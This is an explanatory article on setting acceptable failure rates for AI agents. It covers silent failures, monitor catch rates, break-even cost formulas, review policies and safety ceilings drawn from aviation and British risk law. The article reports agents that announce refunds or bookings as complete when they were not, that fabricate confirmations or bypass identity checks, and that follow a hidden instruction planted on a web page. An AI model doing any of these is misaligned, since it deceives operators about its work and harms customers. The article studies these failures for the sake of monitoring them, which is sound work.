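# Acceptable Failure Rates for AI Agents, and the Failures That Monitoring Misses

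## What counts as a failure, and when a failure is silent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as editing a database, sending an email or making a payment. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Other software turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to the model for the next step. Companies use agents to serve customers, write code and book travel, often without a person checking each step, because checking every step would cancel much of the savings.

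An organisation that uses an AI agent has to accept that it will sometimes fail and decide how often is too often. That limit depends partly on how much money a good result is worth and a bad one costs, and partly on which failures the organisation can detect. People can correct failures that raise an alarm, but some raise none, so an organisation that counts only confirmed alarms will think its agent is more reliable than it is. To set a limit for these silent failures, it needs a definition of failure that applies whether or not anyone notices.

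### Agents, runs and failures

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to final report. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and distinguishes its transcript from its outcome. The transcript is the complete record of messages, tool calls and intermediate results, and the outcome is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

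A failure is a run that misses its goal, breaks a stated rule or causes harm, whatever the agent reports. Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and a customer is owed $40. If no money arrives, the run missed its goal. If the money arrives but the agent skipped the identity check, the run broke a rule. If the agent pays correctly but pastes another customer's address into the confirmation email, the run caused harm. Anthropic sketches similar checks for a refund task: the database must record the refund as processed, and the tool log must record that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid no more than $100.

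An agent's own report is poor evidence that a task succeeded. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a web page while booking a trip, skipped the page snapshot that would have shown the result, and wrote "Perfect!" The booking was incomplete, but the agent created two real calendar events with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

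The definition still leaves room for dispute, because people write goals and rules without foreseeing every case. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. It acknowledges that a service can match its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, so identifying some failures takes judgment. An agent can also fail a test as written but serve the user better. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that benefited the customer. The guide considers a task well-posed if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. Without that agreement, two people counting failures in the same 10,000 runs will get different rates, and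 no statistical method can resolve the difference afterwards.

### Silence depends on the monitor and the deadline

The monitor is everything that can raise an alarm about a run: error codes, automatic checks, human reviewers, and AI judges, which are language models that read the record of a run and decide whether it succeeded. A failure is surfaced if the monitor flags it in time for someone to act on it, and silent otherwise. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on the monitor and the deadline as well as the failure itself, so the same error can be silent in one company and surface in another.

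If the refund agent pays $400 when $40 is due, the payment system accepts the instruction and returns a success code, so a monitor that checks only error codes won't flag the mistake. A rule that compares each refund with the value of the order would catch it before the payment goes out.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) divides failures into loud and silent ones for gateways, the software that routes an application's requests to several providers of language models. Loud failures, such as server errors, crashes and rejected requests, produce a signal in standard monitoring. When a failure is silent, the content is corrupt but the request passes every health check and returns HTTP 200, the web's code for success. In one example from Pandey and Singh's own testing, a gateway kept the histories of many conversations in a single shared store. It worked almost perfectly with five conversations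 at a time, but with a hundred, parallel requests overwrote one another and the model received fragments of other conversations. The share of conversations that kept their continuity fell to about 28%, while every request still returned HTTP 200. Pandey and Singh found the bug only because they were running a benchmark that scored continuity. They classify it as silent because standard monitoring tools missed it, though it would not be silent if the benchmark counted as part of the monitoring.

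Pandey and Singh also argue that detectability almost entirely determines how severe a failure is, so they leave severity out of their scheme. Their evidence is too limited to support this claim, since it consists of five failures, two of them silent, catalogued by two people at one company. One of the loud failures permanently locked an access key out of the gateway, which is severe by most standards. It is safer to assess harm and detectability separately.

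When a monitor detects a failure matters as much as whether it detects it. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, describes a run in which an agent's command to enter the project folder failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent treated the empty output as success and started building a website in the wrong folder. By step 6 it had irreversibly committed to that folder. The first visible sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the version-control tool git returned an error because the folder was not a repository. The warning was correct, but it came 21 steps after the mistake, too late to prevent any of the wasted work.

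Wasted steps in a folder are easy to redo, but money is harder to get back, so an operator has to catch an overpaid refund before the payment leaves. If the accounts department finds the overpayment at the end of the month, the failure still counts as silent, even if it is obvious in the books. The deadline for catching a refund that the agent never sent is later, because the shop can still pay it. An operator therefore has to set a detection deadline for each type of failure before counting how many were silent.

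### Gray failure, the older form of the problem

Cloud engineers met this problem before AI agents existed. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A component in gray failure keeps running but works badly, perhaps dropping some of its network traffic or becoming very slow. Its health checks still pass, so no spare takes over. Designers of such systems had mostly assumed that a component either works or stops, and they built in spares to replace those that stopped.

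In one type of incident, virtual machines had severe network problems, caused for instance by a driver bug. The failure detector relied on heartbeats, which are regular signals that a machine is running. The heartbeats travelled by an internal route that did not use the broken network, so they kept arriving, and no recovery began until a user complained.

Huang and colleagues call the condition underlying gray failure "differential observability", meaning that at least one application using the system registers a problem while the system's own observer does not. They distinguish four cases. If neither registers a problem, there is no failure. If both do, repair follows soon. If only the observer does, either the alarm is false or the system can fix the fault before it affects users. If only the application does, the result is gray failure, in which users are affected but nothing triggers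 a repair. A system can also move from one case to another. In one storage incident, the service running customers' machines recorded a rise in failed disk requests well before the storage service detected anything. Acting during that interval might have stopped a cascade of server crashes.

Huang and colleagues mainly recommend measuring closer to what users experience, though they expect some gap to remain because a cloud provider cannot track how every customer uses the system. For the refund agent, the equivalent is to check the payment record instead of the success code. Their scheme also assumes that affected users know something is wrong, which was true in the cloud cases but is less reliable for agents. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the customer has no reason to complain yet. Neither the customer nor the monitor detects a problem, so the scheme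 would count the case as no failure.

### The forms silent failures take

The simplest silent failure is unfinished work. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) call it an "omission" when an agent stops while the goal is still within reach, raises no error and ends with a fluent reply. The refund agent, for example, might look up the order, politely explain the returns policy and close the conversation without issuing the refund. Naagarajan and Streif distinguish omissions from harmful actions, after which the goal is out of reach.

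In a false success, the agent fails the task but reports it as done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund to a customer's card when the database had no record of one. Advani contrasts this with honest failure, in which the agent admits that it cannot finish or hands the customer to a person. An honest failure still misses the goal, but the admission can alert the operator if monitoring picks it up.

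A run can also reach the right result by breaking a rule. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success", and their examples include bypassing an authorisation step and fabricating a confirmation. The refund agent does this when it sends the right sum to the right customer without verifying who is asking. The final database is correct, so a monitor that compares only end states will miss every failure of this kind. The violation can be found only in the record of the agent's actions. Advani points out that corrupt success and false success never overlap, since the end state is right in the first and wrong in the second.

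A failure can be silent when a tool returns a wrong but plausible value. For example, if the order system returns a price of $89 for an item that cost $39, the agent refunds $89, and every later step is correct given that number. Neither the agent nor anyone reading the transcript later has much reason to suspect the price. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated explicit tool errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% for plausible wrong values.

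The last form requires a system that generates text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in one personal-assistant system. In one, a logging bug put error messages from a failed web request into the store from which the next stage read notes on current topics. The language model, prompted to find themes across the notes, produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), and the system delivered it as a routine digest. The refund agent would fail in a similar way if a payment timed out and it told the customer that the bank was conducting a security review.

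Wu calls this "fail-plausible" and presents it as an escalation of gray failure, because it gives the human reader a false signal rather than depriving the detector of one. The incidents in the whole collection stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. They all come from a single system, and its operator classified them with the help of an AI assistant and without independent annotators. This evidence shows that fail-plausible failures exist, but it is too limited to show how common they are.

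### Counting the four outcomes

Every run either failed or did not, and the monitor either flagged it or did not. Avižienis and colleagues describe the two ways in which a detecting mechanism can itself go wrong: it signals a failure that did not occur, which is a false alarm, or it gives no signal of one that did. They call a failure of the latter sort "unsignaled". (In their vocabulary a "silent failure" is something else, a system that delivers no service at all.)

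The refund agent runs 10,000 times a month and fails in 4% of those runs. Its monitor catches 75% of the failures and also flags 2% of the successful runs.

| Runs in a month | Flagged in time | Not flagged in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 300 surfaced failures | 100 silent failures | 400 |
| Did not fail | 192 false alarms | 9,408 good runs left alone | 9,600 |
| Total | 492 | 9,508 | 10,000 |

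Four measures follow from the table:

- The catch rate is the share of failures that the monitor flags: 300 / 400 = 75%. Statisticians call it sensitivity or recall.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that the monitor flags: 192 / 9,600 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of flags that point to a real failure: 300 / 492 = 61%.
- The silent failure rate is silent failures as a share of all runs: 100 / 10,000 = 1%. It equals the failure rate times one minus the catch rate, or 0.04 × (1 − 0.75).

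Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 192 good runs flagged by mistake. The false-alarm rate is only 2%, but nearly four in ten flags are wrong because good runs outnumber failures 24 to 1. Precision also depends on how often the agent fails. If the agent improved until it failed in only 2% of runs, the same monitor would flag 150 failures and 196 good runs. Precision would drop to about 43%, so reviewers would have less reason to trust each flag.

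The dashboard shows 492 flags, close to 5% of all runs, which is more than the true failure rate of 4%. After reviewers clear the false alarms, 300 confirmed failures remain, or 3%, which is less than the true rate. The missing 100 are scattered among the 9,508 unflagged runs, about one in every 95, and nobody had reason to open those runs. The operator cannot work out the number of silent failures from the flagged runs, because an agent that failed 600 times under a monitor that caught half of the failures would also leave 300 confirmed failures, but with 300 silent ones instead of 100.

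## Calculating a tolerable failure rate from task value and error cost

The cost of each silent failure to the shop determines whether it matters that the refund agent leaves 300 a month instead of 100. The agent is worth using if it saves more money than its mistakes lose, and the break-even rate is the failure rate at which the two amounts are equal. This rate is a ceiling on the tolerable rate, which is the highest failure rate at which the operator will let the agent act with a given degree of autonomy. Most operators will want a tolerable rate below that ceiling, since an agent that only breaks even leaves no savings to pay for the work of introducing it.

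The calculation uses averages, which work for small losses, such as wrong refunds, that even out over thousands of runs. Harms so severe that one could outweigh years of savings need a separate limit.

### What the agent saves over a person

The saving depends on what the shop would do without the agent. Suppose an employee would handle the refunds, at $5.50 each in wages. One in 200 of the employee's refunds goes wrong unnoticed and costs the shop $200, which averages $1 per refund. Computing for the agent and its automatic checks costs $0.50 a run. The agent therefore saves $5.50 + $1.00 − $0.50 = $6 a run, before the shop counts the agent's own failures. If the shop ignored the employee's mistakes, it would underestimate the saving at $5.

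Published comparisons of people and agents have mixed results. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared three people with AI agents on 30 questions about a collection of documents. Even when given the right pages, the people took about four times as long as the average agent and were about 28% less accurate. Some of their errors were basic, such as answering in trillions when the question asked for millions. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents were fast but delivered lower-quality work than people, and sometimes fabricated content to finish a task. Both results are weak evidence about refunds, so the shop would have to check a sample of refunds its own staff handled, using the same definition of failure as for the agent.

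The saving is also easy to overstate if the agent takes the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to staff. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that 20% of cases account for 40% of the labour if they take twice as long as the average case. If the refund agent handed that 20% to staff, the refunds it kept would have cost only about $4.13 each in wages, and the saving per run would fall from $6 to about $4.63. The rest of the example assumes that the agent handles both easy and hard cases.

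### What failures and false alarms cost

A surfaced failure costs the shop $10, because an employee has to undo the mistake and handle the refund by hand. A false alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time to open a good run and clear it. A silent failure costs $200 on average. Some cost nothing, while others lead to money the shop never recovers, disputes with the card company, or customers who leave.

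Many published cost models have no term for the cost of undetected errors. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models what companies save by using language models, assumes that staff catch every wrong answer and redo the work. *ACEM* (2026), which estimates the cost of software projects that use agents, multiplies the share of outputs that reviewers reject by the time needed to rework them, so bad outputs that reviewers accept add no rework cost. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) does include a cost for errors that remain. It assumes that 3% of the agent's actions are wrong and that each error costs twice as much as the human work it replaced. For the refund agent, each error would cost $11, which is close to the cost of a surfaced failure and far below the $200 cost of a silent one. When the paper varies its assumptions about supervision and errors, their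 combined cost ranges from 11.5% to 59% of the gross savings.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, show how an operator might estimate the cost of an error from outside data. They define the "price of error" as what the organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. In their medical diagnosis example, they assume about one malpractice suit per 100,000 diagnoses, an average payout of $500,000, and that two-thirds of suits arise from a genuine error. If 1% of diagnoses are wrong, 100,000 diagnoses contain 1,000 errors, which lead to about $333,000 in payouts, or $333 per error. However, Zellinger and Thomson introduce the same estimate as "about $1,000". Such estimates give little more than an order of magnitude.

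The smaller costs are uncertain too. In a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that handing a customer-service conversation to a person helped much less once the customer's mood had soured. A surfaced failure in the refund agent could therefore cost more than $10 if the customer has already spent ten minutes arguing with the agent. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) argues that forecasts of the return on customer-support agents rarely count repeat contacts, lost goodwill or abandoned purchases. False alarms can cost more than the reviewer's time, because reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers as less reliable as cases pile up.

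### The break-even rule

Let v be the saving per run, p the failure rate, r the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Let S, Q and F be the costs of a surfaced failure, a silent failure and a false alarm. A run ends in a surfaced failure with probability pr, in a silent failure with probability p(1 − r), and in a false alarm with probability (1 − p)f. The agent is worth running as long as the saving covers the expected losses:

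v ≥ prS + p(1 − r)Q + (1 − p)fF

The refund agent has a 4% failure rate and a 75% catch rate. Surfaced failures therefore cost 0.03 × $10 = $0.30 a run and silent failures cost 0.01 × $200 = $2.00, for an expected failure loss of $2.30 a run. Silent failures are a quarter of all failures but account for 87% of that loss. False alarms add 0.96 × 0.02 × $5, or about $0.10 a run. The agent nets about $3.60 a run, or $36,000 a month.

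To find the break-even rate, treat the two sides as equal and solve for p:

p* = (v − fF) / (rS + (1 − r)Q − fF)

The numerator is $6.00 − $0.10 = $5.90, the saving if every run succeeded, minus the cost of false alarms. In the denominator, 0.75 × $10 + 0.25 × $200 = $57.50 is the average cost of a failure, counting both those the monitor catches and those it misses. The rule then subtracts $0.10 because a failed run cannot produce a false alarm. The tolerable failure rate is $5.90 / $57.40, or about 10%.

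A better monitor would greatly raise the break-even rate. If it caught 95% of failures with the same false-alarm rate, the average failure would cost $19.50 and the agent could fail in about 30% of runs before losing money. With no monitor, every failure would cost $200 and the break-even rate would be 6 / 200 = 3%. The actual agent fails in 4% of runs, so it makes money only with the monitor.

It follows that the shop cannot use a single overall failure rate as its threshold. Write x for the surfaced failure rate and y for the silent failure rate, and the rule becomes a limit on a weighted sum:

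9.90x + 199.90y ≤ 5.90

One silent failure uses up as much of the allowance as about 20 surfaced ones. If an agent fails in 8% of runs, the shop gains about $4.35 a run when the monitor catches 95% of the failures, but loses about $2.49 a run when it catches only half. An agent with a lower failure rate can also be worse. One that failed in only 2% of runs, but always silently, would lose the shop $4.00 a run to failures, compared with $2.30 for the present agent.

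Tests on real systems also show that agents with similar accuracy can differ in how much they cost to run. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether an agent, together with a policy for sending some of its cases to people, is reliable enough to deploy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites its finding about two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one had to send 39.2% of its cases to people and the other 29.6%.

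The rule also assumes that staff repair every failure the monitor flags, which is optimistic. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-assisted checks on payments in the main US food-assistance programme, which is run by people and has an error-rate target. Reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target when reviewers corrected 60% of the genuine errors that the AI flagged, and 21 when they corrected all of them. If the refund shop's staff repaired only 80% of flagged failures, the other 60 a month would each cost $200 on top of the $10. The expected failure loss would rise from $2.30 to $3.50 a run, and the break-even rate would drop to just under 7%.

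### When the inputs are guesses

Zellinger and Thomson advise operators who are unsure of their costs to repeat the calculation over a range of values, because the best choice often stays the same across much of the range. The table shows the results for the refund agent, with the saving held at $6 and the other costs fixed.

| Catch rate | Break-even failure rate if a silent failure costs $100 | If it costs $200 | If it costs $400 |
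|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 11% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 18% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 41% | 30% | 20% |

At the present catch rate, doubling the cost of a silent failure to $400 lowers the break-even rate from about 10% to 5.5%. The agent still nets about $1.60 a run and remains worth using until a silent failure costs about $560. The other two costs matter much less. Doubling the cost of a surfaced failure lowers the break-even rate only to about 9%, and doubling the cost of a false alarm barely changes it.

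An error in the catch rate is more dangerous, because the shop can't see it on the dashboard. If the month's 300 confirmed failures are only half of the total, the other 300 cost $6.00 a run and cancel the saving. After the other losses, the shop loses about 39 cents a run, though it appears from its records to be making $3.60. It therefore needs an estimate of the catch rate that is independent of the monitor's flags, which it can get using planted errors, second reviewers and audits.

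### How much to review

The shop could also pay people to check runs that the monitor did not flag. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for a single item. Accepting it without review costs the chance that it is wrong times the loss from an error. Reviewing it costs the reviewer's time plus the loss from any error that remains afterwards. Review is cheaper only if the chance that the item is correct is below

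1 − (chance of error after review) − (cost of review / loss from an error)

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $200, paying a perfect reviewer is worthwhile when a run has less than a 97.5% chance of being correct. Only 39% of flagged runs are correct, so reviewing them is worth the money. About 98.9% of the 9,508 unflagged runs are correct, and reviewing them all would cost $47,540 to prevent $20,000 of losses. If the monitor caught only half of 600 failures, about 96.8% of unflagged runs would be correct, and reviewing them all would be worthwhile. The threshold rises with the size of the loss. It is 99.5% for refunds where a silent failure would cost $1,000, so the shop should check its most expensive refunds even when the monitor hasn't flagged them.

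*Counting the Bandages* (2026) estimates how much time careless review wastes. Over-trusting reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the additional errors they missed added 135 minutes of later work. The 135 minutes depend on both the number of additional errors missed and the experiment's prompt, which stipulated that each missed error would take 600 minutes to fix. With the same number of missed errors, skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if each took less than about 95 minutes to fix.

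The rule for single items treats errors as separate events, but an agent can repeat the same error many times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that reads a hidden instruction on a supplier's web page to ignore a rival's prices. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

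They express the trade-off as an expected cost per action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + ba)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spread, and b measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The first term is the cost of review, which falls as a grows. The second term is the expected harm, which grows faster than a because each unreviewed action makes the others riskier.

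Multiplying out gives T(a) = c + (h − c)a + bha². The slope is h − c + 2bha, and the cost is lowest where the slope is zero:

a* = (c − h) / (2bh)

At that point, leaving one more action unreviewed saves c in review and adds c in expected harm. If h is at least c, the formula gives zero or less, and every action should be reviewed. Darapaneni and colleagues also say that full autonomy is not worthwhile when h is below c and errors spread. Their own formula contradicts this once h falls to c / (1 + 2b) or below, because a* then reaches 1 and the best choice is to review nothing. With b = 1.5, that threshold is a quarter of c.

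Their worked example also has a slip. For b = 1.5, they describe a low-stakes agent whose harm is a third of the review cost and report an optimum of 0.78, so people would review about a fifth of its actions. But a harm of exactly one third gives (1 − 1/3) / (3 × 1/3) = 0.67, so people would review a third of the actions. An optimum of 0.78 requires h to be about 0.30c. Their medium case, with h at 0.8c, does give the reported 0.08. A small increase in h can therefore raise the recommended amount of review by half, which is a problem when operators can only guess at h.

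The refund agent's unflagged runs all go unreviewed, and they cost an average of 100 × $200 / 9,508, or about $2.10 each. Because a is 1 for these runs, that average includes any spread of errors and corresponds to h(1 + b). With b = 1.5, h is therefore about $0.84, less than a quarter of the $5 review cost, so the shop should leave all of these runs unreviewed. Using $2.10 for h by mistake would give an optimum of a = 0.46, and the shop would pay to review more than half of them. If a silent failure costs $400 instead, h doubles to about $1.68, and reviewing roughly a third of the runs becomes worthwhile. Even when the optimum is no review, the shop has a reason to check a sample, to see whether the catch rate is really 75%.

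The model is conceptual. Darapaneni and colleagues write that its parameters are "not estimated anywhere" and call for measuring harm and spread in a real deployment. The model also assumes that reviewed actions do no harm, but in the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read records of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. *READY or Not* likewise treats the success of human review as a declared assumption. When the paper varied that assumption, review success limited the attainable reliability more than the agent's ability did.

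Darapaneni and colleagues propose a separate level of autonomy, a, for each class of action instead of one for the whole agent. They set it to zero where the law requires a human decision and limit it elsewhere by the number of reviewers available. They also borrow a result from Gordon and Loeb's research on computer security, which holds that spending on protection should never exceed about 37% of the loss it guards against. For the refund agent's remaining $20,000 a month in silent failures, the limit would be about $7,400 a month. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly additional spending reduces risk, and Darapaneni and colleagues do not show that those assumptions hold for agents.

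### Losses that fall on other people

So far the $200 has covered only the shop's own losses from a silent failure. If the agent underpays a customer who never notices, the shop keeps money it owes the customer. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, most of the harm falls on the customer whose address was shared. Cost models often exclude such losses by definition. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) defines the cost of an automated error as financial liability, regulatory penalties or damage to reputation. Zellinger and Thomson's $333 for a wrong diagnosis includes malpractice payouts but no other harm to the patient.

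Suppose each silent failure costs customers another $200 that the shop doesn't pay. The full cost of a silent failure is then $400. The break-even failure rate is 5.5% if customers' losses are counted, but still about 10% for the shop alone. Between those two rates, the agent makes money for the shop but loses money overall. At 8%, the shop gains about $1.31 a run while its customers lose $4.00.

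In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that competing firms will therefore deploy too many agents and check them too little. In their model, each firm spends more on checking until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of its own losses. If the firm bears a fifth of the harm, a dollar of checking must prevent five dollars of total harm for the firm to break even. The shortfall grows because checking produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use, which gives each firm a reason to let the others pay for it. Buyers also struggle to distinguish well-checked work from unchecked work, so careful firms cannot charge enough to cover their higher costs and lose out to cheaper rivals.

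The direction of this result follows almost directly from the assumption that firms bear only part of the harm. Its size depends on how large that part is, which the model does not specify. The part may be large in some businesses, because customers who discover a wrong refund complain, leave and tell others. Darapaneni and colleagues add that an agent's actions can also benefit people outside the firm, and a full account would subtract those benefits from the harm. If the benefits were large enough, firms would deploy too little. The concern about over-deployment is stronger for silent failures, though, because customers cannot punish a mistake they never discover.

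Catalini and colleagues propose making firms pay for the harm. Under strict liability, a firm compensates the people its agent harms whether or not it was careless. If the shop had to repay customers the full $200 for every silent failure, its own break-even rate would drop to 5.5%, matching the rate for everyone together. But customers can claim only for failures that they discover and can trace to the agent. If they were compensated in half of cases, the shop's expected cost per silent failure would be $300 and its break-even rate about 7%. Darapaneni and colleagues likewise argue that liability works only if a record connects the harm to the action that caused it. A shop that keeps poor records could therefore pay less, unless the law requires it to keep good ones.

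Catalini and colleagues also suggest mandatory insurance, or financial guarantees proportional to a deployment's scale and potential harm. An insurer that charged more for agents with high silent failure rates would give the shop a reason to reduce those failures before any customer sued. To set the premium, the insurer needs to know how often agents fail and what the failures cost, so Catalini and colleagues want regulators to require standard incident reports and auditable records first. They acknowledge that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider damage that very capable systems could cause.

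## Limits for severe harm and for faults that go undetected

Insurance premiums, liability payments and the break-even rule are all based on average losses, which are a poor guide when a single failure can be ruinous. The operator may have seen too few failures to know the average, and it may not survive the largest one.

Suppose the refund agent publishes the shop's customer database in one run out of a million, at a cost of $1 million. That averages $1 a run, so the agent still appears to net $2.60 a run, down from $3.60. But the shop handles 120,000 runs a year, so it has about an 11% chance of a leak each year. In years without a leak, its records show no sign of the risk. A leak cancels more than two years of gains, and a shop without $1 million in reserve closes before later savings can make up the loss.

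Losses can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous ones make up much of the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α makes huge losses more common. The average loss is αm / (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. If m is $33.33 and α is 1.2, the average is $200, as it is for the refund agent's silent failures. Half of the failures would cost less than $60, and the costliest 1% would account for 46% of the total.

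If α were 1.1 instead, the average would be $367, and the break-even failure rate would drop from about 10% to 6%. The shop could not tell from a month's records which value of α was correct. Even if it found and priced all 100 silent failures, its estimate of α would have a standard error of about 0.12, which is more than the difference between the two values. These figures assume a Pareto distribution, but other heavy-tailed distributions cause the same difficulty.

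Some harm is also irreversible. The shop can refund $40, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. A cost-benefit calculation puts a price on such harm and lets large enough savings outweigh it. By the break-even rule, an agent that saved $60 a run could fail every time and still pay for itself. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, objects in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that weighing costs against benefits puts no upper bound on risk, whereas society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are.

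### Ceilings by severity

Safety engineers therefore set a maximum rate for each type of harm, regardless of what the activity earns. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies aircraft system failures by their effects and sets a separate limit for each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Ceiling, as an average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
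| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Starting from minor failures, each step up in severity lowers the maximum allowed rate by a factor of 100. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each way a catastrophe could happen, and a large aircraft has many. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the objective was fewer than one. Dividing that objective among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions gives a limit of one per billion flight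 hours for each.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe the target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which makes it sound 100 times stricter than it is for the aircraft as a whole. They borrow the idea of treating severe harm separately when comparing AI agents. Their overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They instead apply a hard constraint against any decline in safety.

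Their separate safety score, however, is an average. It multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Four low-severity violations therefore count as much as one high-severity violation, whereas aviation's scale puts a much wider gap between minor and severe failures. An operator that wants to limit catastrophes would have to count severe violations separately.

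The shop could set a ceiling the way the FAA does. If it will accept one database leak in 100 years and can think of ten ways a leak might happen, each may occur in at most one run in 120 million. No practical amount of testing could demonstrate a rate that low. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and designers must assume that any single component will fail, however improbable that is. The shop could likewise assume that the refund agent's model will one day give the worst instruction its tools permit. If the tools show the agent only one customer's record at a time, that instruction can't publish the database unless another safeguard fails too.

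### As low as reasonably practicable

A ceiling does not specify how far below it an operator should go. British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, a test that goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An employer would not have to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but would have to spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

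HSE combines this test with upper limits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for most workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Below 1 in a million, HSE usually asks for no further action unless reasonably practicable measures are available. Between these limits, the ALARP test determines what an employer must do. For an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more, the risk should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure came from ministers' political judgment that the risk from the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable. HSE describes the limits as guidelines and says they "rarely bite", since most British industries do much better.

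The threshold for gross disproportion rises with the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of major hazards, compares the cost of preventing one death with a value of about £1 million. Near the unacceptable limit, an operator can refuse a measure only if the cost is at least 10 times that value. Where the risk is already close to broadly acceptable, a ratio of 1 or 2 may be enough to justify refusal. In separate guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE reports a rule-of-thumb ratio of up to 3 for risks to workers and warns that this analysis can't be the only argument for a decision.

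Reviewing all of the refund agent's unflagged runs would cost about 2.4 times the $20,000 a month in losses that it would prevent. Under the break-even rule, the shop can reasonably decline to do this when the losses are wrong refunds. If the $20,000 stood for injuries to workers, the shop would probably have to pay for the reviews, because the ratio is within HSE's factor of 3.

Both sides of the ratio are uncertain. According to the guidance for inspectors, estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the uncertainty is large, or the worst case threatens many people, HSE expects operators to adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight. Agents with short track records and powerful tools would often meet at least one of these conditions.

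### Detected and undetected faults in IEC 61508

Hidden faults need their own limit. So far, a failure has meant one bad run. A fault is a lasting defect that can spoil many runs before someone repairs it, such as a wrong setting that makes the refund agent accept returns for 90 days instead of 30. If monitoring misses the fault, the damage depends on both how often such faults arise and how long each one lasts.

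IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, deals with this problem directly. It covers equipment such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant, which may sit idle for months and then has to work at once. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, reproduces the bands:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often |
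|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

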